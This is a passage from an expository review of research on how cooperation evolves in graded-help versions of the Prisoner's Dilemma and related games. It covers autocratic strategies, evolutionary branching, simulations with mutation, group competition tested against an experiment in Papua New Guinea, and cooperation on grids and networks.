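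Errors made no difference to this result. Generosity is often explained as a way to keep one mistake from causing endless retaliation. Le and Boyd found that generous players also raise each other's contributions to the most efficient level. Two generous players who open at 0.3 can increase their contributions over time, whereas two players who copy each other exactly stay where they started.

In Le and Boyd's computer simulations, the outcome of an invasion depended on the variance of the mutations, or how much mutants differed from their parents. Outcomes ranged from a stable mixture that maintained cooperation to a complete collapse. Simulations that use only one mutation size could therefore produce either result.

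When each extra unit of help cost more than the one before, cooperative strategies were also less able to invade a population that gave nothing and less able to keep uncooperative strategies out. Comparing a cost of x with a cost of x² shows the second effect. Full help costs 1 point in both cases, but a player who cuts back from 1 to 0.9 saves 0.1 points in the first case and 0.19 in the second.

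### Strategies that control the relation between two payoffs

Invasion analysis concerns populations, whereas McAvoy and Hauert asked what one player can impose on a single partner in a repeated game. They showed that a player can use what they call autocratic strategies to force the two long-run average payoffs into a fixed linear relation, whatever strategy the partner uses. The binary-game strategies that fix a partner's average payoff are one example. In the graded game, the controlling player needs only two levels of help, none and full, even though the partner can choose from infinitely many.

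Suppose B = 3 and C = 1 and the game goes on indefinitely. The controlling player gives full help with a probability that depends on the partner's last level, y. The table shows three such strategies and the average points they produce against two simple partners.

| Strategy | Probability of full help | Partner always gives 1 | Partner always gives 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate | 5y/7 | Player 2.29, partner 1.14 | Both 0 |
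| Generous | (5y + 2)/7 | Both 2 | Player −0.29, partner 0.86 |
| Equalizer | (y + 1)/3 | Player 2.33, partner 1 | Player −0.33, partner 1 |

The extortionate player always earns twice as much as the partner, but the partner's best response is still to give more, because the partner loses 1 point for each extra unit it gives and gets back help worth about 2.14 points on average. Full cooperation earns each player 2 points. When cooperation falls short, the generous player always ends up twice as far below 2 points as the partner. The equalizer holds the partner's average at 1 point.

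This kind of control is possible only if the game lasts enough rounds on average. Enforcing the two-to-one split in the example requires at least a five-in-seven chance of another round, or an average of at least 3.5 rounds. When the game may end, the player's first move must also fall within a suitable range. In simulations with a 95% chance of another round, McAvoy and Hauert paired each of several autocratic strategies with 1,000 randomly chosen partners, and the average payoffs fell along the predicted lines.

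A strategy that can control a partner may still do poorly in a population. If two players both use the extortionate strategy, each has to earn twice as much as the other, which is possible only if both earn 0. The members of a population of extortioners would therefore earn nothing from one another.

Using only two levels can also be wasteful when benefits are curved. In McAvoy and Hauert's example, the maximum level is 2, and the benefit of help flattens as the cost rises. Two players who always give the maximum earn about 0.91 points each, while two who always give about 0.8 earn 2.39. A player who switches between 0 and 2 controls the relation between the payoffs but gives up the best outcome the pair could reach.

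### When one population splits in two

In the continuous snowdrift game, players share the benefit of their combined investments. Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback showed in 2004 that a population of similar players can split into two distinct groups in this game. According to Hauert's EvoLudo tutorial on that work, *The origin of cooperators and defectors*, the two groups can coexist stably even in a well-mixed population, where cooperators have no tendency to meet one another.

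In one example, each player invests an amount x between 0 and 1, at a cost of 4.56x − 1.6x², and receives a benefit of 6z − 1.4z², where z is the total investment. When everyone invests less than 0.6, a mutant who invests slightly more does better because it shares in the benefit it creates, while above 0.6 a mutant who invests slightly less does better. Small mutations therefore move the population to 0.6.

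When everyone invests 0.6, each player earns 3.024 points. A mutant who invests either 0.5 or 0.7 earns 3.026. Both mutants can invade, so the population splits. Players on the low side gain by investing still less and those on the high side by investing still more, until one group invests nothing and the other invests the maximum. About 59% of the population ends up in the high group. Players in both groups then earn about 2.69 points each, less than the 3.024 they earned when everyone invested 0.6.

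The split depends on the shapes of the benefit and cost curves. In this example, the extra benefit from each additional unit shrinks, but the extra cost shrinks faster. If the cost were 4.56x − 1.2x² instead, the population would settle at 0.45, where mutants with higher or lower values would earn less than the residents.

This mechanism cannot work in a one-shot Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma, because the level of cooperation falls to 0 without settling at an intermediate point where a split could begin. But where benefits are shared, small differences in that level can grow until the population consists of full cooperators and full defectors. A population that appears to be playing the binary game may therefore have evolved in a game with graded cooperation.

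### How far the proofs reach

Recent results on repetition in the binary game are more encouraging. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) simulated populations of agents that switched strategies by imitation and mutation. With 100 agents and rare mutations, payoffs stayed low in many versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but with 1,000 agents and a mutation rate of 1%, they reached the maximum in every version in the main comparison. In populations of 1,000 and 10,000, cooperation remained high even when the cost of helping was up to 99.7% of the benefit to the partner.

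Nowak found that cooperation usually collapses when reciprocators drift into being too lenient, much as in Wahl and Nowak's model. Frequent mutation in a large population slows this drift by maintaining a variety of strategies.

The result does not directly extend to graded choices. Strategies in Nowak's simulations specify the probability of cooperating after each possible outcome, but every move is still full cooperation or full defection. No agent can give slightly less than its partner, which is the kind of cheating that small mutations introduce in the graded game. In some simulations of that game, repetition alone was not enough for cooperation. Nowak's mutations also favoured probabilities close to 0 and 1, and without this bias the process reached high payoffs much less reliably.

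A proof that a strategy is stable in a graded game covers only a specified set of rivals, and the strategy may be unstable against a larger set. André and Day's players respond only to the last round and follow the same rule throughout the game, so a partner's response to a small change in one round reliably predicts its response in later rounds. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum showed in 1987 that tit for tat is unstable in the binary game if a strategy's behaviour in one round need not be related to its behaviour in others. André and Day expect the same for graded choices, and they say that without their restriction on strategies, cooperation would be harder to achieve and perhaps impossible.

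They also assume that partners interact long enough to settle, which excludes brief relationships. Some pairs never settle. For example, if one player's slope is 2 and the other's is −1, the first gives much more when the second gives more, and the second gives less when the first gives more, so their levels cycle. André and Day's analysis does not cover such pairs, and their simulations assigned these pairs a payoff of zero.

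McAvoy and Hauert's result places fewer restrictions on the partner, who can use any strategy and remember any number of rounds. But it concerns two players with fixed strategies and does not establish whether a population would adopt an autocratic strategy.

A proof that a strategy can invade a population also doesn't show how long the strategy will take to arise. In André and Day's model, exact copying can spread from any starting frequency, but random mutation over a continuous range of slopes would almost never produce it.

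## Simulated evolution when anyone can meet anyone

Researchers simulate evolving populations of agents to see which strategies appear and what later replaces them. The simplest design uses a well-mixed population, where a strategy's success depends only on how well its users do against random partners.

### One generation, step by step

Suppose a population has two reciprocators, which start at a cooperation level of 0.6 and then copy their partner's last level, and two defectors, which never give anything. The payoff is linear with B = 3 and C = 1, and each pair plays ten rounds.

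If every agent plays every other, the two reciprocators give each other 0.6 in all ten rounds and earn 12 points each. Against a defector, a reciprocator loses 0.6 points in the first round and then stops giving, while the defector gains 1.8. Each reciprocator finishes with 10.8 points and each defector with 3.6.

The program then creates four new agents. Under one common rule, each new agent copies an old one with a probability proportional to the old agent's score. The reciprocators hold 21.6 of the 28.8 points, so each new agent has a 75% chance of copying a reciprocator. The program then mutates a few copies. One might open at 0.57 instead of 0.6, or return slightly less than it receives. The new agents replace the old ones and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of generations.

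The result can reverse if each agent meets only one random partner per generation. There are three ways to pair the four agents, and the reciprocators meet each other in only one of them. In the other two, both reciprocators face defectors and lose. *The importance of selection rate in the evolution of cooperation* describes a similar effect in the binary game with 100 agents, where defection was more likely when agents played few games between selection events.

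### What a reader needs to know about a simulation

A final cooperation rate means little without the payoffs, the number of rounds and the number of partners per generation. If some agents play more games than others, it also matters whether the program compares their total or average scores.

Nowak also found that maximum cooperation occurred under a narrower range of conditions when selection was very strong, meaning that small differences in score had very large effects on who was copied. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) reports that intermediate mutation rates raise cooperation in repeated games, and Le and Boyd found that the size of the mutations determined whether cooperation survived an invasion.

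Readers also need the population size, the starting population, the length of each run and the number of independent runs. The set of strategies that mutation can produce is the easiest setting to overlook, and it has had a large influence on the results for graded games.

### Neural networks that choose a level

In 1996, Paul Harrald and David Fogel used small neural networks as players. Each network took in the last three levels chosen by each player, combined these six numbers in a middle layer of simple units, and produced the next level. The payoff was a linear formula that approximated the values 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each parent network produced a copy with small random changes to its internal weights, and the networks with the highest scores survived.

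Networks with only two units in the middle layer showed no tendency to evolve cooperation. With 20 units, cooperation could emerge, but it usually stayed below the maximum and was prone to collapse. Harrald and Fogel concluded that cooperation required some minimum complexity.

Even a network with two middle units can reciprocate approximately, since tit for tat only requires it to repeat the partner's last level. The larger networks may have done better because random changes to their weights produced useful strategies more often. If so, the minimum applies to this way of evolving strategies, not to reciprocity in general.

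### Why more moves can mean less cooperation

Other researchers approached the graded game by adding a few intermediate moves to the binary one. The table shows a version with four evenly spaced levels of cooperation. Each entry is the player's own payoff.

| Player's level | Partner gives 1 | Partner gives 2/3 | Partner gives 1/3 | Partner gives 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
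| 2/3 | 4.33 | 3 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 1/3 | 4.67 | 3.33 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 5 | 3.67 | 2.33 | 1 |

This is the linear payoff with B = 4 and C = 1, plus 1 point for each player. In early simulations of such games, mutual cooperation emerged less often than in the binary game and was less stable when it did. Paul Darwen and Xin Yao identified two causes in *Why more choices cause less cooperation in iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2001).

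A population can get stuck at partial cooperation. Suppose that all agents give 1/3 and earn 2 points per round. An agent that offers 2/3 earns only 1.67 unless its partner responds by giving more. If the partner also moves to 2/3, both earn 3. To discover this, the population needs some agents that respond to generosity with generosity, but it contains few of them once it has settled on one level. Agents in the binary game can get stuck only at full defection, while those in the continuous game can also get stuck at 1/3 or 2/3.

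The other cause is that extra moves allow stable partnerships between unlike strategies, which Darwen and Yao call symbiotic. For example, suppose two types of agent recognise each other by their opening moves. Agents of the same type give each other 1/3 and earn 2 points each. When the types meet, one gives 2/3 and earns 4.33 points, and the other gives 1 and earns 2.67. Each type earns more with the other type than with its own, so each has an advantage when rare, and neither disappears. In a well-mixed population, the less generous type settles at about 78%, and the average payoff is about 2.5, well below the 4 points of full cooperation.

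More choice can also help cooperation. *Evolutionary consequences of behavioral diversity* (2016) found this in public goods games, in which players contribute to a common pot that grows and is then shared out. Extra levels of investment helped cooperation when returns were low and hindered it when returns were high. Some people had used the earlier results to oppose a proposed US missile defence system, arguing that more options between peace and total war make peace less likely. Darwen and Yao questioned that argument in *Co-evolution in iterated prisoner's dilemma with intermediate levels of cooperation* (2002).

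### The effect of encoding and mutation

Part of the difference between binary and graded games may come from how programs store strategies. Ishibuchi, Ohyanagi and Nojima mention binary strings, neural networks and decision trees among the forms researchers have used.

A strategy can be a lookup table with an opening move and a reply to every combination of the two players' last moves. The binary game has four combinations, so the table has five entries and there are 32 possible strategies. With four moves, the table has 17 entries and there are about 17 billion possible strategies. A population of 100 agents could include every such strategy in the binary game, but only a tiny fraction of those in the four-move game.

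Mutation also affects lookup tables and neural networks differently. Changing one entry in a lookup table alters the reply to only one situation, so an agent might reply generously to a gift of 1/3 but give nothing after a gift of 2/3. Changing one weight in a neural network usually shifts many replies at once, and similar gifts tend to get similar replies. Two programs with the same payoffs and number of moves can therefore produce very different mutants.

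Chong and Yao tested the importance of this variety in *Behavioral diversity, choices and noise in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2005). They found that the way a program represented strategies could significantly change the outcome by changing how varied the population's behaviour was. Occasional mistakes had little effect and frequent ones discouraged cooperation, but populations with more varied behaviour coped better with mistakes. The finding that more moves reduce cooperation therefore depends partly on how strategies are encoded. Yao and Darwen had earlier added reputation to a graded game in *How important is your reputation in a multi-agent environment* (1999).

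### Two explanations for kindness to strangers

The choice of possible strategies is also central to a much larger study of why people cooperate with strangers they may never meet again. One explanation is that human psychology evolved in small groups, where most encounters led to others. Delton and Krasnow (2014) defend this view with the example of a stranger at an airport. You lose a little by being kind to someone you never see again, but you could lose much more by treating a future partner badly, so evolution would favour erring towards kindness.

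A rival explanation is that selfish people did better than cooperative people within each group, but groups with many cooperators outcompeted the others. Critics doubt that competition between groups was strong enough, because migration and selection within groups would soon have made all groups alike.

In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) simulated each mechanism alone and then both together. In their game, two players each start with 1 unit. The first player sends any part of their unit to the second, and the amount sent doubles. The second player then sends back any part of their own starting unit, which also doubles. Each player ends with 2 units if both send everything and 1 unit if both send nothing.

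As in Wahl and Nowak's model, a strategy consists of an opening transfer and a response to the partner's last transfer. Two numbers describe a straight-line response: the amount the player sends after receiving nothing and the amount it sends after receiving a full transfer. The table gives an example of each type.

| Type | Reply to nothing | Reply to a full transfer | Two such players in a long game |
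|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reciprocity | 0 | 1 | Stay at the opening level |
| Escalating | 0.4 | 1 | Rise to full cooperation |
| De-escalating | 0 | 0.4 | Fall to nothing |
| Ambiguous | 0.6 | 0.9 | Settle at about 0.86 |

An ambiguous strategy gives more than an uncooperative partner and less than a very cooperative one. In some of Efferson and colleagues' simulations, a strategy had two dimensions, one for the opening transfer and one for the response, and only the first three types could arise. In others, a third dimension let the two ends of the response rule change separately, which allowed ambiguous strategies. A fourth dimension allowed curved responses.

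The simulated populations had 40 groups of 24 agents, and agents within a group met at random. The researchers compared the following settings.

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Dimensions of a strategy | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Agents leaving each group per generation | 8 or 16 |
| Time of migration | Before or after the game |
| Groups that change location per generation | 0, 20 or 40 |
| Effect of resources on which group wins a competition | None, or one of three strengths |
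| Starting population | All perfect reciprocators, all selfish, or random |

The settings for group locations and competition applied only when groups competed. With the three scenarios included, this produced 936 combinations, and the researchers ran 50 populations for each.

### Why repetition alone failed

When groups did not compete and strategies had only two dimensions, cooperative reciprocity spread and persisted under a wide range of conditions. With three or four dimensions, it often spread but never lasted. Increasing the number of interactions from 100 to 1,000 made little or no difference, and cooperation stayed very low even when transfers quadrupled instead of doubling. Reducing migration almost to zero raised cooperation only slightly.

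The collapse began when cooperation was high. Suppose everyone opens with a full transfer and uses an escalating strategy. They all send 1 and earn 2 units per interaction. Because nobody sends 0, a player's score is the same whether it would reply to a transfer of 0 with 0.4 or with 0.6, so that reply can drift by chance.

But the difference matters when an ambiguous mutant arrives. Suppose the mutant responds as the residents do when it receives nothing, but sends only 0.9 after receiving a full transfer. The table shows average earnings per interaction in a long game.

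| Residents | Earnings among residents | Mutant's earnings against residents |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating, reply to nothing is 0.4 | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Escalating, reply to nothing is 0.6 | 2.00 | 2.02 |

A mutant saves 1 unit for each unit it holds back. If residents give 0.4 in reply to a transfer of zero, they reduce their own transfers by 0.6 for each unit held back, and the mutant loses 1.2 because transfers are doubled. If they give 0.6, they reduce their transfers by only 0.4, and the mutant loses 0.8. That is less than it saves, so the mutant can invade the more forgiving population.

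Once the ambiguous strategy has taken over, its users earn about 1.86 each. They respond weakly to a partner who sends less, so de-escalating players can exploit them. A player who sends nothing after receiving nothing, and 0.4 after a full transfer, earns about 2.09 from them. When such players become common, they earn only 1 unit from one another, but an ambiguous player who meets one earns 0.86, so both the ambiguous strategy and cooperation disappear.

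Ambiguous strategies also appeared only briefly in the simulations, so Efferson and colleagues argue that researchers can't exclude them merely because few people seem to use them. Changing one end of an ordinary escalating or de-escalating rule is enough to create an ambiguous strategy, and using it requires remembering only the partner's last transfer.

This collapse resembles the one in Wahl and Nowak's model, where cooperative strategies drifted towards too much forgiveness. Mistakes can prevent such drift in the binary game because they reveal differences between strategies that otherwise behave alike. Mistakes did not help in Efferson and colleagues' graded game, where they left the results for three and four dimensions essentially unchanged. With two dimensions, they slowed the spread of cooperation so much that repetition alone failed there as well.

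### Why group competition alone failed

In the group competition scenario, each agent played once with a partner from its own group (the ingroup) and once with a partner from a neighbouring group (the outgroup), using a separate strategy for each. Neighbouring groups sometimes competed, though less often when they were similar, and the winner replaced the loser with a copy of itself.

Cooperation within groups evolved only when migration was low and happened before the game, and when the outcome of a competition was as sensitive as possible to the difference in resources. This was one of the 16 possible combinations of these settings.

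The timing mattered because migrants took their earnings with them. Suppose that each of the 24 members of a cooperative group earns 2 units, and each member of every other group earns 1. The cooperative group leads its rival by 24 units after the game. If 16 members then leave and 16 agents from other groups replace them, the lead falls to 8 units before the competition begins. With 8 migrants, the lead would fall only to 16.

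Winning could also undermine a group's later advantage. A cooperative group that defeated its neighbour left a copy of itself next door. If groups never moved, the winner might next have to compete against that copy, and neither would have an advantage. Most earlier models in effect assumed that winners next met unrelated groups.

### Why the two together succeeded

In the third scenario, ingroup partners played repeatedly and groups competed. Cooperation within groups often evolved under conditions where neither mechanism alone produced it. Efferson and colleagues call this effect super-additive because it exceeded the sum of the two separate effects. Cooperation could evolve in populations that began entirely selfish, with high migration and with groups that never moved. The combination did not always lead to high cooperation, but it could work without the restrictions that each mechanism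 needed by itself.

Repeated meetings gave cooperative strategies a chance to become established. Two escalating players who meet many times earn much more than two de-escalating ones, so a group of escalators has more resources. When drift let ambiguous strategies into a group, that group became less productive and more likely to lose to one that was still cooperative. Competition between groups therefore kept removing those where cooperation was breaking down, even though only about 4–7% of the variation in strategies was between groups.

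Agents evolved low opening transfers and de-escalating responses towards outsiders. They did not necessarily withhold all help, partly because encounters with outsiders had little effect on reproduction, so some features of the response could drift.

The case against repetition alone is strong within this model, but it may depend on how mutation works. Efferson and colleagues point to earlier studies of the binary game in which repetition alone rarely raised cooperation above 50%. More recently, Nowak obtained very high cooperation in that game with large populations and frequent mutation. Efferson and colleagues varied six characteristics, but not the mutation rate. They also did not vary the share of mutants that copy exactly, which allowed perfect reciprocity to take over in André and Day's simulations. Different mutation rules might therefore make repetition more effective in the graded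 game.

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) has since applied the same three scenarios to language models, but it does not address the dispute about mutation.

### The test in Papua New Guinea

Efferson and colleagues compared the evolved strategies with the behaviour of people from two farming groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka. The groups lived about 30 kilometres apart, and nobody remembered any hostilities between them. The team ran the experiment in the local language, Tok Pisin. Bernhard speaks it and had lived in the area for 15 years.

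Each player received five kina, about half of a high daily wage for informal labour. The first player sent the second a whole number of kina from zero to five, and the experimenter doubled the amount. Before learning what the first player had sent, the second player stated how much they would return for each of the six possible amounts. The experimenter then took the return stated for the amount actually sent, doubled it, and gave it to the first player. Each pair played once. Players knew their partner's group but not their partner's identity.

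The simulations made different predictions for this game.

| Scenario | Ingroup partner | Outgroup partner |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition alone | Low opening, de-escalating | Low opening, de-escalating |
| Group competition alone | Low opening, de-escalating | Low opening, de-escalating |
| Both together | High opening, escalating | Low opening, de-escalating |

The predictions for competition alone exclude the rare combination of settings in which it produced cooperation.

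People's choices matched the last row. For first players, the odds of sending more than any given amount were about 6.3 times as high with an ingroup partner as with an outgroup partner. For second players, the odds of returning more were about 4.7 times as high. Differences this large would be very unlikely if group membership made no difference (P < 0.001 for both). Second players in both kinds of pair returned more after receiving more, but they escalated with ingroup partners and de-escalated with outgroup partners.

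The experiment provides good evidence about how these people treated the two kinds of partner. It supports the combined mechanism less strongly, because the prediction for repetition alone depends on which strategies are available. Without ambiguous strategies or mistakes, repetition led to cooperative reciprocity, so repetition alone would also have predicted generosity towards ingroup partners, as supporters of that explanation have long expected. The results favour the combined mechanism over repetition alone only if ambiguous strategies could arise in ancestral populations and spread as they did in the model.

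### From a possible cause to a historical one

Simulated evolution can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce cooperation under stated rules. Here, selfish populations became cooperative when repeated play was combined with group competition, though no one had programmed the agents to prefer cooperating. The study also showed that a seemingly harmless restriction on strategies could make repeated play alone look sufficient when it wasn't.

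What suffices for cooperation still depends on the rules that a simulation holds fixed. Most models, for example, keep the payoffs constant while strategies evolve. *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014) let both evolve in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation fell dramatically, and the payoffs eventually changed so much that the game was no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

A simulation also cannot establish that its mechanism operated in a real population. The people in Papua New Guinea may have inherited the tendencies that evolved in the model, or they may have learned them. Someone who regularly deals with their own group, and whose neighbours expect generosity, might carry those habits into an anonymous game. The experiment measured behaviour at one point in time, so it cannot show whether people inherited or learned these tendencies.

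Efferson and colleagues ran so many combinations because little is known about how often ancestral people moved between groups or who moved. The combined mechanism worked across many of these possibilities, which makes it more plausible. The researchers note that confirming it would require knowing which groups fought each other and who died, not just that ancient wars were common.

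## Simulated evolution on grids, networks and in groups

In a well-mixed population, generous and stingy agents receive help from the same mix of partners, so those who give less get higher payoffs. This can change when agents meet only their neighbours and copy strategies from them. Strategies then spread between neighbours, so generous agents tend to end up beside each other and receive more help than agents elsewhere. Whether this makes up for what they lose by giving depends on the payoffs, the number of neighbours and the copying rule.

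### The border between two strategies

Suppose agents fill a large square grid and each plays its eight neighbours. Agents on the left half give 1, those on the right half give 0, and the payoff is linear with B = 3 and C = 1. Away from the border, givers earn 16 points and non-givers earn nothing. At the border, a giver has five giving neighbours and earns 7 points, while a non-giver has three and earns 9.

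Givers score much higher overall, but non-givers score higher at the border between the two groups. If every agent copies its highest-scoring neighbour, border givers keep giving because the givers behind them earn 16. Border non-givers have no neighbour that earns more than 9, so they don't switch either, and the border doesn't move. If each agent instead picks one neighbour at random and copies it only if it scored higher, with the same grid and payoffs, some border givers will pick a non-giver and switch. No border non-giver will switch, so the area occupied by givers shrinks.

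Giving spreads under both rules if B is more than four times C, because givers at the border then outscore the non-givers there. The same threshold applies to levels of 0.51 and 0.50, because the linear payoff shrinks all score differences in proportion, so graded choice does not affect which side wins in this example.

*Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* (2009) describes the same sensitivity in the binary game, where grids help cooperation much less when copying involves chance than when agents always copy their best neighbour. Exact formulas for when evolution favours cooperation exist only under special conditions, according to *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (2026), so researchers rely heavily on simulations.

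### Growth from near zero

In 1999, Killingback, Doebeli and Knowlton simulated the Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma on a 70 by 70 grid of agents. They connected the grid's opposite edges so that every agent had eight neighbours. They used the benefit curve 8(1 − e⁻ᴵ) and the cost curve 0.7I from the earlier example. Each agent added up its payoffs and then copied the investment of its highest-scoring neighbour, with a 1% chance of mutation.

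At the start, no agent invested more than 0.0001. The average investment rose to about 1.05 and fluctuated around that level, whereas in a well-mixed population playing the same game it ends at zero. Two agents who both invest 1.05 each earn about 4.5 points per encounter, compared with a maximum of 5.6 when both invest about 2.4.

The border calculation may explain why investment stopped well short of 2.4. With eight neighbours, a small increase in investment spreads if the partner gains more than four times what the investor gives up, here more than 2.8 points per unit. The benefit curve flattens as investment grows, and its slope falls to 2.8 at an investment of 1.05. The calculation ignores ragged borders and chance, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, it indicates that the final level depends on how agents meet and copy each other, not only on what is best for a pair.

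Ifti and colleagues tested whether the result required all agents to update simultaneously. They gave each agent its own random clock and got about the same average after 2,000 to 3,000 generations. Making mutations ten times rarer and ten times smaller slowed the rise and reduced the fluctuations but did not change the average.

### How many neighbours are too many

Ifti and colleagues then enlarged the neighbourhood, keeping the payoffs and the copying rule the same. A radius of 2, for example, includes everyone up to two squares away in any direction.

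| Radius | Neighbours | Final average investment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | About 1.05 |
| 2 | 24 | Close to 1.05 |
| 3 | 48 | About 0.85 |
| 4 | 80 | About 0.6 |
| 5 | 120 | About 0.04, sometimes 0 |

In a larger neighbourhood, agents near the edge of a generous cluster meet more low investors from outside it, whose high scores lead them to invest less. Killingback and colleagues had expected the critical radius to depend on the size of the grid, but it stayed at about 5 on larger grids. On a small grid of 30 by 30 with a radius of 4, random fluctuations sometimes wiped out cooperation, so a single run could be misleading.

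In these runs, agents played with and learned from the same neighbours. Ifti and colleagues also let the playing and learning radii differ, using fractional values. With a radius of 1.4, an agent included most of those in the second ring with a probability of 40%. When agents played within a radius of 2 but learned within a radius of 1.5, investment was very low, and at a learning radius of 1.4 it fell to zero. Cooperation also failed when the learning radius exceeded the playing radius by more than about 0.5. When the two radii could evolve along with investment, they moved closer together and investment stayed fairly high.

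The researchers also placed agents on networks. In their model of a social network, people introduce their acquaintances to one another, so two acquaintances of the same person often know each other, a property called clustering. A random network, in which any two agents are equally likely to be linked, has little clustering. Cooperation disappeared when agents averaged about 150 links in the social network and about 20 in the random one, regardless of network size.

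Ifti and colleagues considered this strong evidence that clustering sustains cooperation. But the number of links also varies much more between agents in the social network. Agents with many links play more games and can earn higher total payoffs, which makes others more likely to copy them. Szolnoki and Chen (2019) point out in *Gradual learning supports cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game* that, in the binary game, cooperation on very uneven networks drops sharply when researchers divide each agent's payoff by its number of links. Some of the gap between 150 and 20 may therefore come from unequal numbers of links. All these thresholds also come from simulations that used one pair of benefit and cost curves and agents who always copy the best neighbour.

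### An equation for any network

Ranjbar-Sahraei, Bou Ammar and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Arbitrary Complex Networks*, replaced random copying with an equation that applies to any network. An agent i with k neighbours and a cooperation level of xᵢ has the payoff

Fᵢ = b × (sum of its neighbours' levels) − c × k × xᵢ.

It compares this with the payoff of each neighbour j using the imitation formula introduced earlier, with β in place of 1/κ, which gives a number pᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. Its level then changes at the rate

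dxᵢ/dt = (1/k) × sum over neighbours of pᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ).

An agent's cooperation level moves towards that of each neighbour, and moves faster towards those of higher-scoring neighbours. Here p is the speed of this movement, whereas in most imitation models it is the probability of copying a neighbour completely. The outcome therefore involves no chance once the starting levels are set.

Suppose b = 4, c = 1 and β = 1, and two linked agents start with cooperation levels of 1 and 0. The giver moves quickly towards the non-giver because it scores 5 points less, while the non-giver moves slightly towards the giver, and both end up at about 0.14. If one had to copy the other completely, they would almost always end at 0.

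The researchers used the same values of b, c and β on networks of 20 to 800 agents with an average of 2 to 20 links each. Half the agents started at 1 and half at 0. In regular networks, all agents have the same number of links, while in scale-free networks most have few links but some, the hubs, have many. The highest average level was 0.75 in scale-free networks and 0.65 in regular ones. Levels were highest in large networks with few links per agent. In a binary model with the same payoffs, cooperators were much less likely to survive on scale-free networks, and they died out on regular networks in every setting.

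Ranjbar-Sahraei and colleagues concluded that their model better explains why cooperation can prevail in social networks. Their comparison with binary agents doesn't show that graded choice is the reason, because their agents also move only partway towards a neighbour's level of cooperation, while the binary agents switch completely. The model also has no mutation, so if everyone settles at 0.65, no agent ever tries 0.64. In other models, such small reductions drive cooperation down.

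The researchers also suggest that a final cooperation level of 0.9 in the continuous model corresponds to cooperators winning 90% of runs in a binary model. Their own results on regular networks don't fit this, since cooperation in the continuous model reached 0.65 where cooperators in the binary model always died out.

Their analysis of small disturbances showed that, on a regular network, any level from 0 to 1 is a stable equilibrium if all agents share it. This is almost inevitable under the update rule, because agents who all have the same level have no other level to move towards, and if a few deviate, nobody can move outside the range of levels already present. No particular level is favoured, so if everyone slipped from 0.65 to 0.60, they would stay at 0.60. The result also doesn't establish evolutionary stability, because the model has no mutants.

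For other networks, the researchers examined the eigenvalues of the matrix in their equation, which can indicate whether disturbances grow, and found no positive ones. They considered this a plausible sign of stability when the matrix changes slowly, but did not prove it.

### Copying in small steps

Szolnoki and Chen tested partial copying more directly. Their agents had 22 possible strategies, from always defecting to always cooperating, with 20 probabilities of cooperating in between. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point, defecting against a cooperator earned between 1 and 2, and the other two payoffs were 0.

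When agents on a square grid copied their neighbours exactly, the intermediate strategies died out and the results matched the binary game. At a temptation of 1.02, about 40% of the agents ended up as cooperators, and no cooperators survived above 1.038.

The outcome changed when agents moved only one step towards a successful neighbour's strategy. At a temptation of 1.2, the whole population settled on cooperating about 40% of the time, whereas exact copying would have left only defectors. Cooperation rose further with smaller steps. These slowed the spread of both cooperation and defection, but they slowed defection more. The effect also appeared on random and scale-free networks. In a third version, agents went one step beyond the neighbour they were copying, and the population returned to the binary result.

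Levels of cooperation in these simulations are probabilities, but *Gradual learning and the evolution of cooperation* (Jimenez, Lugo and San Miguel, 2009) studied resistance to imitation in the spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma itself. Szolnoki and Chen describe its finding as similar to their own. Partial copying is therefore a likely reason for much of the cooperation in the 2014 network model. Graded choice still matters in that model, because an agent with only two moves cannot change its level of cooperation slightly.

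### Binary, graded and mixed strategies on the same networks

Jun Tanimoto and colleagues at Kyushu University compared the three kinds of strategy in a long series of simulations. Kokubo, Tanimoto and Hagishima (2011), in *A study on how Continuous and Mixed strategies differently enhance network reciprocity*, placed 4,900 agents on a grid, two kinds of small-world network (mostly local links with a few shortcuts) and a scale-free network. Graded agents received the interpolated payoff, and mixed agents received the payoff of the move they made. Each agent copied its highest-scoring neighbour.

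The reward was 1 and the punishment 0. The researchers varied how far the temptation exceeded the reward and how far the sucker's payoff fell below the punishment. They ran each of the 121 combinations 100 times. Theorists had proved that binary, graded and mixed strategies share the same equilibrium in well-mixed populations. On networks, graded agents on average cooperated at least as much as binary agents, and mixed agents cooperated more than either.

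The differences depended on the reason for defecting. The table compares games with only one reason to defect. These games are borderline cases of the Prisoner's Dilemma because two of the four payoffs in each are equal.

| Reason to defect | Result on the grid and small-world networks |
|---|---|
| Greed: the temptation exceeds the reward | Graded and mixed agents cooperate more than binary ones |
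| Fear: the sucker's payoff is below the punishment | Mixed agents cooperate far more than graded or binary ones |

When greed is the only reason to defect, giving lowers the giver's payoff in proportion to the partner's level of cooperation, so giving to someone who gives nothing doesn't lower it at all. On the grid, populations limited to full cooperation or full defection collapsed into defection once the temptation passed a certain point. Populations that could also choose intermediate levels settled at such levels, which fell gradually as the temptation grew. This is one of the clearest cases in which allowing intermediate levels changes the outcome under the same copying rule.

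When fear is the only reason to defect, a mixed agent who usually cooperates will sometimes, by chance, defect while a less cooperative partner cooperates, and so outscore that partner. A graded agent who gives more than its partner always scores less in that encounter. Kokubo and colleagues suggest that the mixed agents' occasional wins help more clusters of cooperators survive the early rounds. The advantage of mixed strategies disappeared on scale-free networks, where graded and mixed agents cooperated about equally and slightly more than binary ones. Results there varied widely between runs, probably because a hub's starting level of cooperation spread to much of the network.

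Tanimoto (2017), in *How does resolution of strategy affect network reciprocity*, found that adding strategy levels raised cooperation compared with the binary game, although for mixed strategies more levels did not always mean more cooperation.

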